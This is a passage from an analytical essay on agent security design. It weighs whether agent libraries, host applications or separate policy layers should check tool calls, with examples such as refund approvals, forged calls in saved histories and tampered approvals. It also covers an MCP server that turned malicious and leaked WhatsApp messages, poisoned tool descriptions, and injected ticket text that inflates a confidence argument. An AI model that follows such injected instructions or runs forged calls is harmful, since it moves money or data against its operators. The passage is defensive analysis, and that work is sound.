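Operating-system designers met a similar problem in the 1970s. Researchers at Carnegie-Mellon University built Hydra, a kernel (the privileged core of an operating system) for a computer with many processors. *HYDRA* (Wulf, Cohen and colleagues, 1974) describes mechanisms that protect each reference to an object against improper operations. *Policy/Mechanism Separation in Hydra* (Levin, Cohen and colleagues, 1975) explains the underlying principle that the kernel should consist almost entirely of mechanisms, while software outside it should set the policies for scheduling, memory and protection. The purpose was to let researchers try a new policy without changing privileged code.

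Consulting outside software on every decision would have been too slow, so Hydra's designers often let applications set parameters that the kernel applied on its own. Agent libraries let the host do something similar with deny rules, which the library applies by itself, but they also offer approval callbacks, which consult the host each time.

Hydra supports leaving refund thresholds to the host, but it is weaker support for the way current libraries behave. Hydra's kernel was privileged, so ordinary programs couldn't bypass its protection mechanism, whereas an agent library often shares a process with the application, and any other package there could interfere with it. Hydra also required a program to hold a capability, an unforgeable reference that carries specific rights, before it could access an object. A program therefore had no access unless someone had granted it, while in Microsoft's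 framework a tool runs unless someone has set an approval requirement. Although they were committed to separating policy from mechanism, Levin and colleagues left a little policy in the kernel to settle conflicting requests for physical resources, and only as far as fairness required. This kept a minimum guarantee that didn't depend on the applications.

#### The end-to-end argument

The other classic support for this view comes from computer networking. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) discussed how to divide functions between a network and the applications that use it. They argued that some functions can be implemented "completely and correctly" only with the knowledge and help of the applications at the two ends.

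"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" takes as its main example copying a file from one computer to another. The network can check each packet, but a faulty disk or a memory error in either computer could also damage the file. The receiving application therefore has to check the whole file after writing it to disk, whatever the network has done. The network's own checks then only save time by catching some errors early.

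The parallel with refunds is close. The host has to check the amount against the order, however well the library checks the schema.

The end-to-end argument has limits here, some of which the original paper states. In a passage that Witchel (2025) quotes for students in *End-to-end Arguments in System Design*, the paper calls the argument a guideline and "not an absolute rule", and warns that the end points must be identified with care. With an agent, the end point depends on the check. For a cap on refunds, it is arguably the ledger, which is beyond the host's web application. For checking whether a tool call really came from the model, the relevant parties are the model's vendor and the library that received its response, and the host's knowledge of customers and orders doesn't help. The end-to-end argument therefore gives the host the decisions that depend on its business, but not all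 other decisions.

Saltzer and colleagues also saw a use for security in the lower layer, because automatically encrypting everything that enters the network could help stop a misbehaving program from leaking information. An agent that follows instructions hidden in a customer's ticket is also a misbehaving program, so someone who accepts the end-to-end argument can still want checks below the application.

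### Shared responsibility in cloud computing

Microsoft's phrase "shared responsibility" is familiar from cloud computing, where such a split has worked well enough for large companies to depend on it. Amazon Web Services (AWS) is responsible for security "of" the cloud, which covers the buildings, the hardware and the software that runs its services, while customers are responsible for security "in" the cloud. A customer who rents a virtual machine has to update its operating system and configure its firewall. A customer who uses AWS's managed file storage has no operating system to update but still decides who can read the files.

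The split is workable because each duty is named and assigned, and someone can check whether it has been done. Outside auditors examine AWS's controls, and customers can read the reports. Customers can also run tools to check their own accounts, for example by listing every storage area open to the public.

Microsoft's agent guidance is good at naming duties and assigning them to owners. Some of these duties are easy to test. A developer can request a file outside the permitted directory and see whether the tool refuses, or request a $4,000 refund and check that nothing reaches the ledger before an employee approves it. Others have no obvious test, such as the advice that tools with broad impact should get "more scrutiny". Microsoft also specifies less about the library's responsibilities than a cloud provider does about its own. It states some of the framework's behaviour, including that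 text without a stated role counts as the user's and that sensitive data enters the logs only if someone enables this. But the guidance has no list of guarantees for an auditor to check, such as a promise that a tool marked as needing approval never runs without it.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification is also precise in some places and vague in others. One optional feature copies a tool's arguments into the headers of a web request. For this feature, the specification defines the permitted characters and the exact range of whole numbers, and it requires clients to reject any tool that breaks the rules. An automated test could check all of this. For access control, the specification requires servers to implement "proper" controls, but two competent engineers could disagree about whether a server had them.

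Clear documentation doesn't ensure that customers meet their responsibilities. After years of customers accidentally publishing private files, AWS changed its defaults in April 2023 so that new storage areas block public access unless the customer turns the block off. Customers still set the policy, but forgetting to set one no longer exposes their data.

EU law divides responsibility for AI oversight in a somewhat similar way. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, while it is in use. The provider, which develops the system or puts its name on it, must build in oversight measures where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out, or do both. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence,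 training and authority. A provider therefore can't leave oversight to the deployer without working out what the deployer needs to do. These roles match libraries and hosts only loosely, because a company that builds an assistant for its own use is normally both provider and deployer, and the maker of the library inside it may be neither. Article 25 requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing what information and help they will give the provider, but it exempts most free and open-source components, an exemption that would cover many agent libraries. None of these duties applies yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. A support assistant for a kitchen shop would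 probably not count as high-risk.

### When the host cannot do its part

Giving a duty to the host achieves little if the host's developers don't know they have it. The end-to-end paper gives an example from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where a network checked data on each link between gateways, the computers that passed it along. Programmers assumed that this made the whole route reliable, so they didn't write a check into their applications, where the paper argues it belonged. But nothing protected the data while it sat in a gateway's memory. One faulty gateway occasionally swapped two bytes as it copied data, and over time it damaged source files of an operating system. Their owners had to repair the files by comparing them with old printed listings.

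A developer who imports an MCP library could easily assume that it handles safety checks. In a blog post introducing a toolkit that performs such checks, Microsoft notes that the specification advises clients to ask for confirmation of sensitive operations, show the arguments first and validate the results, but that most MCP SDKs leave this to the host application by default. Someone who installs the SDK and gets a tool working may never read the page that lists these duties. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), from the US National Security Agency (NSA), warns that open-source frameworks let developers deploy MCP servers quickly without fully understanding the security implications. Its example is a weather service that is deployed without restrictions and later reused to process sensitive data about people at the same location. The original developer had little reason to restrict the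 service, and whoever reuses it may assume that it is already restricted.

Some developers know that the host is responsible for approvals, but their host lacks the information it needs to handle them. According to the NSA, a server that a user has already approved can often change its capabilities or its access to data without a new approval. Researchers demonstrated this with a malicious server connected to the same agent as a WhatsApp tool. The server's description was harmless when the user installed and approved it but turned malicious after the second use, and the agent then handed over WhatsApp messages without the user's approval.

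MCP has a notification for changes to a server's list of tools, but it depends on the server to send it, and a malicious server can choose not to. A host could save a copy of each tool's description and ask for fresh approval when the text changes. That would catch the WhatsApp attack, but not a change in what a tool does while its description stays the same. If the courier's `track_parcel` tool started selling delivery addresses to advertisers, the host would see the same name, schema and correct answers as before, so it couldn't warn users on a consent screen. The host can still limit the damage by sending the courier only a parcel number and no address, but it has to decide this before anything goes wrong.

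Duties can also move when a protocol changes. The July 2026 version of MCP removed sessions, which had let a server connect one request with the next. Model Context Protocol (2026) suggests that servers instead issue a handle, such as a basket number, and have the model pass it back in later calls. The model then carries the handle through a conversation that may contain hostile text. Suppose the courier's server issues handles for damage claims, and text in a ticket leads the assistant to use another customer's handle. The host's rules may allow the call, because the tool is permitted and the argument has the right form. The server therefore has to check that the caller may use that claim, as Model Context Protocol advises in non-binding guidance. Akamai, which sells security products, says the new version ends the hijacking of protocol sessions but warns that state managed by applications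 creates new opportunities for abuse. A developer who updates a server by following only the instructions for replacing sessions could miss this check.

The Model Context Protocol overview for the previous version also said, again with a lower-case "must", that users must approve any request by a server to use the host's model (called sampling). The drafts for the new version omit this principle because sampling is being phased out, but the feature remains fully functional for at least twelve months. A developer maintaining an older host during that time still needs the approval step but would no longer learn about it from the overview.

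Sometimes the library has information that the host lacks. The Claude Agent SDK's approval callback receives the tool's name and arguments, which the company's code can use to check the price of the oven and find an employee to approve the refund. The code can't tell from them whether the model just requested the refund or someone inserted the request into a saved conversation. The library runs the loop, so it could record which calls arrived in a model's response and check the request against that record. This check requires no knowledge of the company's customers, refund limits or staff, so the argument that only the host knows enough doesn't apply.

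## The view that the library must be safe by default and verify what it runs

Supporters of stricter libraries accept that only the company can judge whether a $4,000 refund is reasonable. They object when a library runs a tool that nobody has decided whether to allow, or runs a call without checking that the model or an authorised person produced it. The host can't easily fix either problem, because a developer who forgets a rule doesn't know it is missing, and the host's approval code usually receives only a tool's name and arguments, which don't show who produced the call.

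A library's default can decide what happens in many applications. According to Vercel's *AI SDK 7*, the company's AI SDK, an agent library for TypeScript, has over 16 million weekly downloads. Automated builds inflate that number, but the package is still widely used. AI SDK's *Tool Approvals* explains that, by default, a tool with an execute function runs automatically when the model calls it. Developers can change this, but those who never read the page on approvals will release applications that run these tools without approval.

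### Fail-safe defaults and complete mediation

Both demands are much older than AI agents. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) set out eight principles for designing systems that control access to data. Saltzer later co-wrote the end-to-end paper, which supports leaving many decisions to the host.

The principle of fail-safe defaults is that a system should refuse access unless someone has granted it. A mistake in such a system usually blocks something legitimate, which somebody soon notices, whereas a mistake in a system that allows access unless someone has forbidden it usually lets something through, which can go unnoticed in normal use.

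Suppose the support assistant's developer forgets to set a rule for `issue_refund`. If the library refuses tools that have no rule, the first test refund fails before any customer has used the assistant. If the library runs them, the test succeeds, and the developer may not notice the omission until the accounts department asks about a $4,000 refund.

Complete mediation is the requirement that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". Saltzer and Schroeder applied it to recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation. They concluded that a system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and that designers should be sceptical of saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check. Both conclusions apply to an agent that resumes on Monday from a conversation saved on Friday. The source of the saved tool call needs to be identified, and the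 employee's approval is the remembered result of an earlier check.

The library can most easily identify the source of each call, by checking the call against its own record of what the model returned. A host could do the same by routing its model traffic through a proxy, but its developers would then be rebuilding part of the library, and every other host's developers would have to do the same.

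### What AWS, Google and Vercel changed

In August 2026, Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi, co-founders of Stealth, presented flaws in agent software from AWS, Google and Vercel at the Black Hat security conference. The Hacker News (2026) compared the flaws with the vendors' advisories. In each case, the software accepted data that looked like a tool call or an approval without checking that a model turn had authorised it. In several cases the model never ran, so the system prompt and the model's safeguards had no effect.

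The table also includes a related flaw in Vercel's AI SDK, which the company had fixed in June.

| Product | What the runtime trusted without checking | Fix | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCore harness, an agent service that AWS runs | A tool call supplied by the caller | The service rejects such calls before they reach the agent loop | AWS |
| Strands Agents for Python, AWS's open-source library | A tool call in the conversation history | AWS documented the behaviour | The application's developer |
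| Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), tool confirmations | An approval in the session history | ADK checks the approval against the original call | Google; developers then upgrade |
| Google's ADK, resumable mode | A tool call in a user's message | ADK rejects such calls | Google; developers then upgrade |
| Vercel's packages for running Codex and OpenCode | A program that appeared to be an approved helper | Each request needs a one-time authorisation | Vercel; developers then upgrade |
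| Vercel's AI SDK, tool approvals | An approval sent back by the user's browser | The SDK rechecks the call and can verify a signature | Vercel; developers upgrade and turn on signing |

On the standard ten-point severity scale, the AWS service's flaw scored 8.6, Google's confirmation flaw 9.3, and the flaws in Vercel's two packages 6.3 each. Only authenticated users of the service could exploit the AWS flaw, and Vercel's flaws could be exploited only if untrusted code was already running in the agent's sandbox. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), the impact was limited to the tools configured on a given harness. For the support assistant, those tools would still have included refunds. The Hacker News notes that the advisories don't address whether anyone used the flaws against a live deployment, so they are evidence of missing checks but not of actual losses.

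A flaw in how Google's ADK confirms tool calls is the best evidence for stricter libraries. ADK lets a developer mark a tool as needing confirmation, and the example in Google's documentation is a reimbursement above $1,000. But ADK didn't verify that the tool belonged to the agent, that it needed confirmation, or that the confirmed arguments matched those of the original call, according to the entry Google supplied for NVD's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026), in the US government's vulnerability database. Developers who followed Google's documentation had no obvious reason to suspect this, since the confirmation screen would have worked normally in every test. OSV's *CVE-2026-18236* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source flaws, lists version 2.5.0 as the fix.

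An attacker could exploit the flaw only if they could add to or alter the session history, so a host that fully protected its history was safe from it even with the old version. AWS relies on the same condition when it defends Strands.

### AWS's case for leaving the check to the application

Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History* tells developers that an agent treats its message history as trusted input, and that they should build that history from their own application, not from anything a caller can influence. Ingber and Ivgi told The Hacker News that AWS considered the behaviour the customer's responsibility under its shared-responsibility model, and that it changed the documentation instead of the code.

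AWS's guide *Security and access controls* divides the duties similarly. It makes AWS responsible for the managed harness's code, including the structure of the requests the harness accepts. Customers who deploy their own agent code on the underlying service, AgentCore Runtime, have to reject or remove tool calls from the input themselves.

This position is reasonable in several respects. Suppose the kitchen-equipment company accepts only plain text from customers and keeps each conversation in a database that only its own application can write to. A customer then cannot put a tool call in the history, and a check in Strands would protect the company only if another defence failed. AWS also compares its service with message queues and other cloud services that act on whatever an authorised caller sends. Similarly, people don't expect a database library to work out whether the application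 meant to send a query.

Resuming from a saved tool call is also useful. The Strands Agents release notes list as a new feature that the agent skips the model when the latest message contains such a call. If the support assistant's server restarts after the model has requested `search_orders` but before the search has run, the application can load the conversation and run the search immediately. This avoids a second model call, in which the model might choose something different. A library that refused every saved call would make such recovery harder.

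But a conversation history is easier to mishandle than a database query, because programmers know that a query is a command, while a history looks like a transcript. It is also common to accept a history from the user's browser. In the usual chat design for Vercel's AI SDK, the server keeps no conversation state and rebuilds the history on every turn from what the browser sends. A developer who used the same design with Strands could expose the company's tools without writing any code that looked wrong.

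AWS's managed service also shows that a product can support resumption and still verify what it runs. When the application has to run certain tools for the harness, the harness stores the model's call in the session and accepts a result only if it matches that pending call. Strands itself has a narrower path that restores a tool call the agent stored before an interruption. Verification is easier in the managed service because AWS controls the storage, while an open-source library has to work with whatever database the application uses. But Strands could run saved calls only when the developer has marked the history as trusted, which would keep the feature and make the decision visible in the code.

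The comparison with cloud computing also doesn't fully support AWS. Cloud customers may have to install security updates, but they don't have to write them, whereas Strands customers have to add the missing check themselves. AWS supplies a short function for this that removes trailing tool calls from an untrusted history, but warns that it doesn't make the rest of the history safe. For example, an invented search result could still lead the model to treat a customer as having bought a $4,000 oven.

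In April 2026 a contributor proposed removing the shortcut from Strands, but the project closed the proposal on 19 June without adopting it. The Hacker News found the shortcut still in the main version of the code on 5 August. AWS's guide still assigns the duty to customers who deploy their own agents, which suggests that AWS hasn't changed its position, although the guide doesn't show what the latest Strands code does.

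AWS did fix a companion package, Strands Agents Tools, that month instead of telling customers to filter their input. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-78379* (2026), the package's tool for running Python code asks the operator for approval, but input from elsewhere could switch the request off. From version 0.8.5, only a setting in the operator's environment can do so. Perhaps AWS treated this case differently because it had promised an approval step in this tool but had never promised that Strands would check where a saved call came from. A developer who hadn't read the documentation would struggle to tell the two cases apart.

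### Binding an approval to one refund

Suppose a customer's $4,000 oven has a faulty door. The assistant requests a $400 refund, and an employee approves it on Friday. When the run resumes on Monday, the amount in the conversation is $4,000, because of a bug or because someone changed it.

With Vercel's AI SDK, the company's configuration might include the following:

```
toolApproval: {
  issue_refund: async ({ order_id, amount }) => {
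    const order = await findOrder(order_id);
    if (amount > order.paid - order.refunded) return 'denied';
    return amount >= 100 ? 'user-approval' : undefined;
  }
},
experimental_toolApprovalSecret: process.env.TOOL_APPROVAL_SECRET
```

The function denies any refund larger than the part of the price not yet refunded, requires approval for refunds of $100 or more, and allows smaller refunds to run. The last line enables signing.

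When the run resumes, the SDK repeats two checks that it could have made on Friday. It checks the arguments against the tool's schema, which 4,000 satisfies, and runs the company's function again. The function returns `user-approval` because the customer paid $4,000 and has received no refund, and the conversation contains an approval. Without signing, the $4,000 refund would go through even though the host's price limit worked correctly.

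Until June 2026, the SDK made neither check on resumption. NewReleases' *github vercel/ai ai@6.0.202*, a copy of the release notes, describes how earlier versions took approved calls from the browser's messages and ran them without revalidating them. Vercel credited Anthropic's security team and its Claude model in the fix.

The signature is what catches the changed amount. When the server asks for approval, it calculates a short code from the details of the call and a secret key:

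$$s = \mathrm{HMAC}_k(n, i, a)$$

Here $n$ is the tool's name, $i$ the ID of the call, $a$ its arguments and $k$ the key, which never leaves the server. HMAC is a standard method for producing such codes, and nobody without the key can feasibly calculate the right code for different details. On Friday the server signs a call in which the amount is 400. On Monday it recalculates the code with 4,000, gets a different code and rejects the approval before the refund runs. Vercel recommends this for higher-risk approvals because it prevents tampering between the request and the resumption.

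Google's ADK would catch the same change without a key. It now looks up the original call in the session and compares its tool name and arguments with those in the confirmation. The amount is 400 in the original and 4,000 in the confirmation, so ADK would block the refund. Someone who could also rewrite the record of the original call could make the two match, so the company still has to protect its session store.

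Repeating the policy check also prevents a second refund if a colleague already issued a full refund by phone over the weekend. The signature on the $400 approval is still valid on Monday, but the company's function finds nothing left to refund and returns `denied`, so the AI SDK stops the call. The library ensures that the check runs, but the company must write the function that looks up the current balance.

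A repeated approval is harder to catch. Suppose the network fails just after the refund goes out, and the browser sends the same messages again. The name, ID and arguments are unchanged, so the signature is still valid. The order still has $3,600 left to refund, so the company's function allows another $400. The signed details don't record that the first refund was paid, so `issue_refund` should reject a call ID it has already processed.

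The packages that connect Vercel's SDK to the coding agents Codex and OpenCode guard against repeated tool calls. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-64650 Detail* and *CVE-2026-64651 Detail*, the component that passes on tool requests now accepts one only if it matches an authorisation for that exact tool and input, based on a model event that the software observed. Each authorisation is short-lived and works once, so a second $400 refund would need a second request from the model. The short life suits a tool that runs within moments of the request, but an approval that has to last from Friday to Monday needs to be stored another way.

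Strict binding is inconvenient when the employee has a good reason to change the call. If she decides the door is worth only $300, editing the arguments invalidates the signature, so the host has to reject the call and have the model make a new one. The library described in TanStack's *Tool Approval* lets the approver send edited arguments with the approval, and the server validates the whole decision before running the tool. This is easier for the employee, but the refund no longer matches what the model requested, so the record has to show who changed the amount.

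None of these designs establishes that an employee gave the approval. The AI SDK's signature shows that the server asked about a $400 refund, but the answer comes from whoever is using the browser, which in the support assistant is the customer. The company has to collect the decision on a separate page that requires an employee's login. Sample code can obscure the need for this check. For amounts over $1,000, the reimbursement tool in the TypeScript example in Google's ADK documentation reports that a manager approved as soon as a confirmation arrives, without checking who sent it.

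A provenance check also doesn't show whether a request is justified. If text hidden in a ticket causes the model to request a $400 refund, the request comes from a real model turn and passes every check of its origin, so the host still needs its price limit and its reviewer.

Mediation in the AI SDK is incomplete as well. Its approval rules don't apply to tools that the model's vendor runs on its own servers. Subagents, which handle part of a task for the main agent, can't use the rules for their tools either. If the company moved `issue_refund` into a subagent, it would have to put the check inside the refund function.

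### What strict defaults cost

Vercel leaves signing off unless a developer supplies a key, citing backward compatibility. Once signing is on, the SDK rejects any approval request without a valid signature. If the company turned signing on over a weekend, Friday's unsigned requests would presumably fail on Monday, and employees would have to review them again. Every server that might resume a run also needs the same key, so one misconfigured server could reject genuine approvals at random.

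The SDK's stricter validation can have similar effects. Some applications transform a tool's input before showing it for approval, for example by removing a field. To verify the approved version later, the SDK has to keep the original input, and it may reject older histories that lack it. Keeping the original also reduces privacy, because the removed field stays in the stored messages and in the data sent to the browser.

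More checking code also means more code that can be wrong. NewReleases' *github vercel/ai ai@7.0.36* records that Vercel later had to fix the signature because it combined the signed details ambiguously, so one signature could be valid for two different sets of details. The earlier *github vercel/ai ai@7.0.19*, also from NewReleases, includes a fix to preserve signatures when an approval changes from pending to answered. Before that, the SDK was apparently losing some signatures, which would make a strict server refuse approvals that employees had given. These bugs still support putting the check in a shared library, because Vercel could fix each one once for everybody, whereas a company that had written its own signing code might never have found the ambiguity.

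Version 7.0.19 also added functions that fingerprint the tools on an MCP server and detect later changes, such as the one in the WhatsApp attack. But the application must still store the fingerprints and decide how to respond, so a developer who doesn't know about the functions gets no protection from them.

Requiring approval for every tool by default would be much more disruptive than verifying where calls come from. If the support assistant handles 200 tickets a day, and each involves reading the ticket and searching the orders, employees would face 400 approval requests a day before considering any refunds. People who approve hundreds of harmless requests may stop reading them. The library could instead make developers choose whether a tool needs approval when they register it. This would still fail safely, and the developer would only have to make four decisions once. A provenance check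 adds no requests when it works, because it runs in code and stops only calls that have no valid origin.

Some developers will turn off safety checks that get in their way, and phone apps give some idea of how many. Android by default checks the certificate that identifies a server before an app sends it encrypted data, but a developer can replace that check. In *Why Eve and Mallory Love Android*, Fahl, Harbach and colleagues (2012) analysed 13,500 popular free apps and found that 1,074 of them, about 8%, contained code that accepted any certificate or one issued for a different server. Such code is convenient for testing against a server without a valid certificate, and easy to leave in afterwards. The other apps either kept the default check or had no use for it, so the default still protected many users of apps whose developers had never thought about certificates.

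Saltzer and Schroeder also argued that people apply protection correctly when it is easy to use and fits what they are trying to do, a principle they called psychological acceptability. This is a reason for agent libraries to make the exceptions narrow. A developer who only wants to resume saved searches should be able to allow that for `search_orders` without also allowing it for `issue_refund`. The model and its callers should also be unable to change the setting, as is now the case with AWS's Python tool.

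## The view that a separate policy layer should decide each tool call

The Claude Agent SDK configuration described earlier splits the kitchen-equipment company's refund policy across a hook, an approval callback and the list of pre-approved tools. If the company builds a second assistant with OpenAI's library, its developers have to write the policy again in different terms, and anyone who wants to raise the threshold has to find every copy.

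Some developers and researchers therefore propose a control layer between the agent library and the tools. It checks each tool call against rules stored in a separate file, rather than in the library's settings or the host's code, and returns a decision. The library still runs the agent loop, and the company still chooses the rules.

### Rules in one file

The Agent Control Specification, an open format for agent policies that Microsoft (2026) announced on 2 June, is one attempt at a separate policy layer. Microsoft says its customers were patching together classifiers and custom checks throughout their code. Such checks are hard to audit or reuse, and those that use a library's own hooks need rewriting for every other library. General-purpose policy engines already exist, but they have no built-in way to specify when in an agent's loop to apply a rule.

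A single file also makes changes easier to review. If the company keeps its policy under version control, which records every edit and its author, raising the refund threshold from $100 to $1,000 is a one-line change that the accounts department can approve or reject. The same edit inside `approveRefund` might be mixed in with 300 lines of unrelated code. This helps even if the layer does nothing to stop a determined attacker, but only as long as developers don't add exceptions elsewhere.

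### How Microsoft's toolkit handles a call

Microsoft released its open-source Agent Governance Toolkit as a public preview in April 2026. Siddique's *Governance at the Speed of Agents* describes its pairing with Microsoft's own Agent Framework, in which the framework runs the agent and the toolkit enforces policy on it. The toolkit also has adapters for more than 20 libraries, including LangChain and the OpenAI Agents SDK.

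For tools on MCP servers, the toolkit can act at three points. One is before the model sees a tool, when a scanner searches the tool's description for hidden instructions and compares its name with those of known tools. In Microsoft's example, a tool called `read_flie` has a description containing an instruction to send file contents to an outside address, and the scanner gives it a risk score of 85 out of 100. Microsoft suggests hiding tools that score above 30 and adjusting that threshold to suit the application. The scanner might have caught the poisoned description on the courier's server if the wording resembled one of its stored patterns.

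The policy engine evaluates each tool request the model makes. After a tool runs, a sanitiser can strip credentials and suspicious instructions from its result before the model reads it.

*Agent Governance Toolkit*, a post by a Microsoft employee (mosiddi, 2026), describes a policy engine that combines pattern matching with a classifier that estimates what an action is meant to achieve. The post warns that developers must review and customise the sample rules before using them in production. The classifier complicates Microsoft's description of the toolkit's enforcement as deterministic, because it could give the same answer every time and still misjudge an attack absent from its training data. A rule that caps refunds, by contrast, gives the right answer whenever its inputs are right.

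The host has to act on the engine's decision. In Microsoft's .NET sample, the host calls `EvaluateToolCall`, throws an error if the result is a denial, and otherwise calls the tool. If a developer leaves out the check for a denial, a refund can go through even though the engine denied it. The sample also runs the tool with cleaned arguments that the toolkit returns, so a host that used the model's original arguments would be running something the toolkit hadn't approved. Adapters save developers some of this work by connecting to a library's hooks, but enforcement then presumably depends on how those hooks behave, including when they crash.

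The toolkit logs each attempted call and the decision on it. It cryptographically links each entry to the one before, so editing an old entry leaves a detectable mismatch. Microsoft's post introducing the toolkit says the logs also record execution outcomes, but the company's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* says the log doesn't verify whether an action succeeded in the outside world. If the bank rejects a refund an hour later, the log still shows that the toolkit allowed the refund and the tool executed it, so somebody has to compare the log with the ledger.

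### Three refunds under one policy

This constructed policy follows the layout of Microsoft's examples, with simplified conditions:

```
version: "1.0"
default_action: deny
rules:
  - name: allow-lookups
    condition: "tool_name in ['read_ticket', 'search_orders']"
    action: allow
    priority: 10
  - name: allow-refunds
    condition: "tool_name == 'issue_refund'"
    action: allow
    priority: 10
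  - name: email-customer
    condition: "tool_name == 'send_email' and to == account_email"
    action: allow
    priority: 10
  - name: review-large-refunds
    condition: "tool_name == 'issue_refund' and amount >= 100"
    action: require_approval
    priority: 50
  - name: cap-refunds
    condition: "tool_name == 'issue_refund' and amount > refundable"
    action: deny
    priority: 100
```

Several rules can match one call, so the toolkit needs a strategy for resolving conflicts. Here the company has chosen to apply the matching rule with the highest priority.

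| Tool call | Matching rules | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Refund $40 for a $40 kitchen scale | `allow-refunds` | Runs |
| Refund $4,000 for a $4,000 oven | `allow-refunds`, `review-large-refunds` | Waits for approval |
| Refund $99 for a $15 whisk | `allow-refunds`, `cap-refunds` | Denied |

If the courier's server adds a new tool, no rule matches it and the default action blocks it.

The toolkit offers three other strategies, and the choice matters as much as the rules. If any matching "allow" wins, all three refunds run. If any matching "deny" wins, the whisk refund still fails, but it's unclear from Microsoft's one-line description what happens to the oven refund, where an "allow" rule conflicts with an approval rule. Under the third strategy, the most specific rule wins, so a rule for one agent beats a rule for one tenant, which beats a global rule. A company that sells support software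 to many shops might like this because each shop could set its own approval threshold. But a shop could also override a global cap meant to protect everyone.

The toolkit's editions for different programming languages may also differ. A comment in the Rust edition's source code, on docs.rs, says the engine evaluates rules in order and the first match wins. If so, all three refunds would run, because `allow-refunds` comes before the stricter rules. But the code also has a setting for the conflict strategy, so the comment may be incomplete. The company should run the three refunds as tests in whichever edition it uses.

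Two of the values in the policy, `refundable` and `account_email`, don't appear in the model's request, so the host has to look them up and supply them with each check. If it supplies an out-of-date balance, the engine will apply the rule correctly to the wrong number. The host therefore still has to know about orders and customers, even after the policy is moved into a file.

### What Microsoft's 60-prompt test shows

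Microsoft tested agents with 45 adversarial prompts and 15 valid ones, matched to a list of ten risks for AI agents from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks. When safety instructions in the prompt were the only protection, the policy violation rate was 26.67%.

Microsoft's post gives no corresponding figure for the toolkit. According to maxrave.dev's *Agent Governance Toolkit treats AI agent safety like infrastructure*, the project's README gives 0.00%. PolicyLayer's *Microsoft AGT Proved Deterministic Enforcement. Where the Next Problem Starts* also reports 0% for the same scenarios. Both are second-hand accounts, and PolicyLayer sells products in this area.

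The 26.67% could mean 12 violations in 45 prompts or 16 in 60. Microsoft says "more than one in four adversarial scenarios succeeded", which suggests 12 of 45 but doesn't rule out 16 of 60. If there were 16 violations and all came from adversarial prompts, attacks would have succeeded in 16 of 45 cases, or about 36%.

If the figure is 12 of 45, which is the more likely reading, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 41%. That interval assumes the prompts are a random sample of the attacks an agent would face, which a hand-picked set almost certainly isn't. The rate could also change considerably with a different model, and Microsoft's post doesn't name the one it tested. The test is still decent evidence for Microsoft's modest conclusion that nobody should treat a model's obedience to instructions as a security boundary, since a handful of successful attacks would be enough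 to show that.

The score of zero mostly shows that the rules covered the attacks in the test. If a rule forbids `delete_file` and every call goes through the engine, no prompt can produce a permitted `delete_file` call. Microsoft built the toolkit and ran the evaluation, so the rules and the attacks may have suited each other unusually well. Even if the 45 attacks were a random sample, zero successes would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 6%.

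A violation rate also doesn't measure whether the agent remained useful. A layer that denied every call would score 0% too, so the result for the 15 valid prompts matters as much as the one for the attacks.

Most importantly for the dispute over responsibility, Microsoft's test compares a policy layer with instructions in a prompt, not with the permission rules and hooks in existing libraries. Those rules and hooks also run in code outside the model, and a competent developer could use them to block the same calls. To show that a separate layer is better, someone would have to give two groups of developers the same policy, have one group use the toolkit and the other use a library's own settings, and count the mistakes in each.

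### AgentGuard, Agentao and Progent

In *AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a small client inside the agent sends each tool call to a central server, which evaluates it and returns a decision for the client to enforce. Adding the client takes about ten lines of code. One server can cover agents on several machines, so the company could change its refund threshold for all its assistants at once.

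AgentGuard's rules use attributes such as the agent's role, the tool's properties, the arguments, the destination address and the history of the session. A rule could allow only agents with the role "support" to issue refunds, and only once per session. The server can also refer a call to a language model or a person.

Someone who takes over the agent's process can't edit the rules on the separate server, but could bypass the client and call the tool directly. They might also send the server false attributes, since the agent supplies its own identity, role and trust level. Luo and colleagues don't specify what the client does when it can't reach the server. It would have to deny refunds, so the support assistant couldn't pay anyone during a network failure.

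Agentao, the open-source runtime from Jin and colleagues, keeps the decision inside the runtime but separates what the model proposes from what the host authorises. It applies fixed safety checks first, then the restrictions of a read-only mode, deny rules for the current run, the host's rules and the rules of the current mode. A careless "allow" in the host's rules can't override the earlier checks. If none of these settles the call, Agentao asks for confirmation when the tool's own settings require it and otherwise runs the tool. That last step is in tension with the paper's statement that ambiguous cases fail closed, because a developer who forgot both the rule and the tool's confirmation setting could leave refunds running unattended.

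Jin and colleagues illustrate the design with a support-ticket agent much like the kitchen company's. In their example policy, the agent may send a reply to a customer if the call's `confidence` argument is at least 0.9. But the model writes that argument. A ticket containing the sentence "you are completely certain about this reply" might be enough to raise it from 0.7 to 0.95, and the policy engine would then follow its rule and allow the call. The paper presents the example as separating the model's judgement from the host's authorisation, but the host's rule relies on the model's rating of its own confidence. A refund cap doesn't have this weakness as long as the host looks up the balance.

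Progent, a 2025 system by Tianneng Shi and colleagues, applies programmable privilege policies to an agent's tools. Luo and colleagues group it with systems that enforce predefined policies. They argue that existing system-level defences cover too few risks, fit poorly with existing agents and make policies complicated to write.

Their evidence for this is a table comparing AgentGuard's features with those of ten other systems, including Progent and Microsoft's toolkit. They report no attack success rates or delays for AgentGuard. Jin and colleagues say they haven't measured Agentao's accuracy, speed or effect on how well agents complete their tasks, and offer three illustrative cases instead. These papers show that the designs can be built, but they give little reason to prefer one over another, and a feature table written by one system's developers can't settle which is better.

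### When two allowed calls cause harm

Microsoft's limitations page describes an agent that is allowed to read a database and post to Slack. The agent could read the customer list and post it in a public channel, because the toolkit checks each call separately and the policy allows both.

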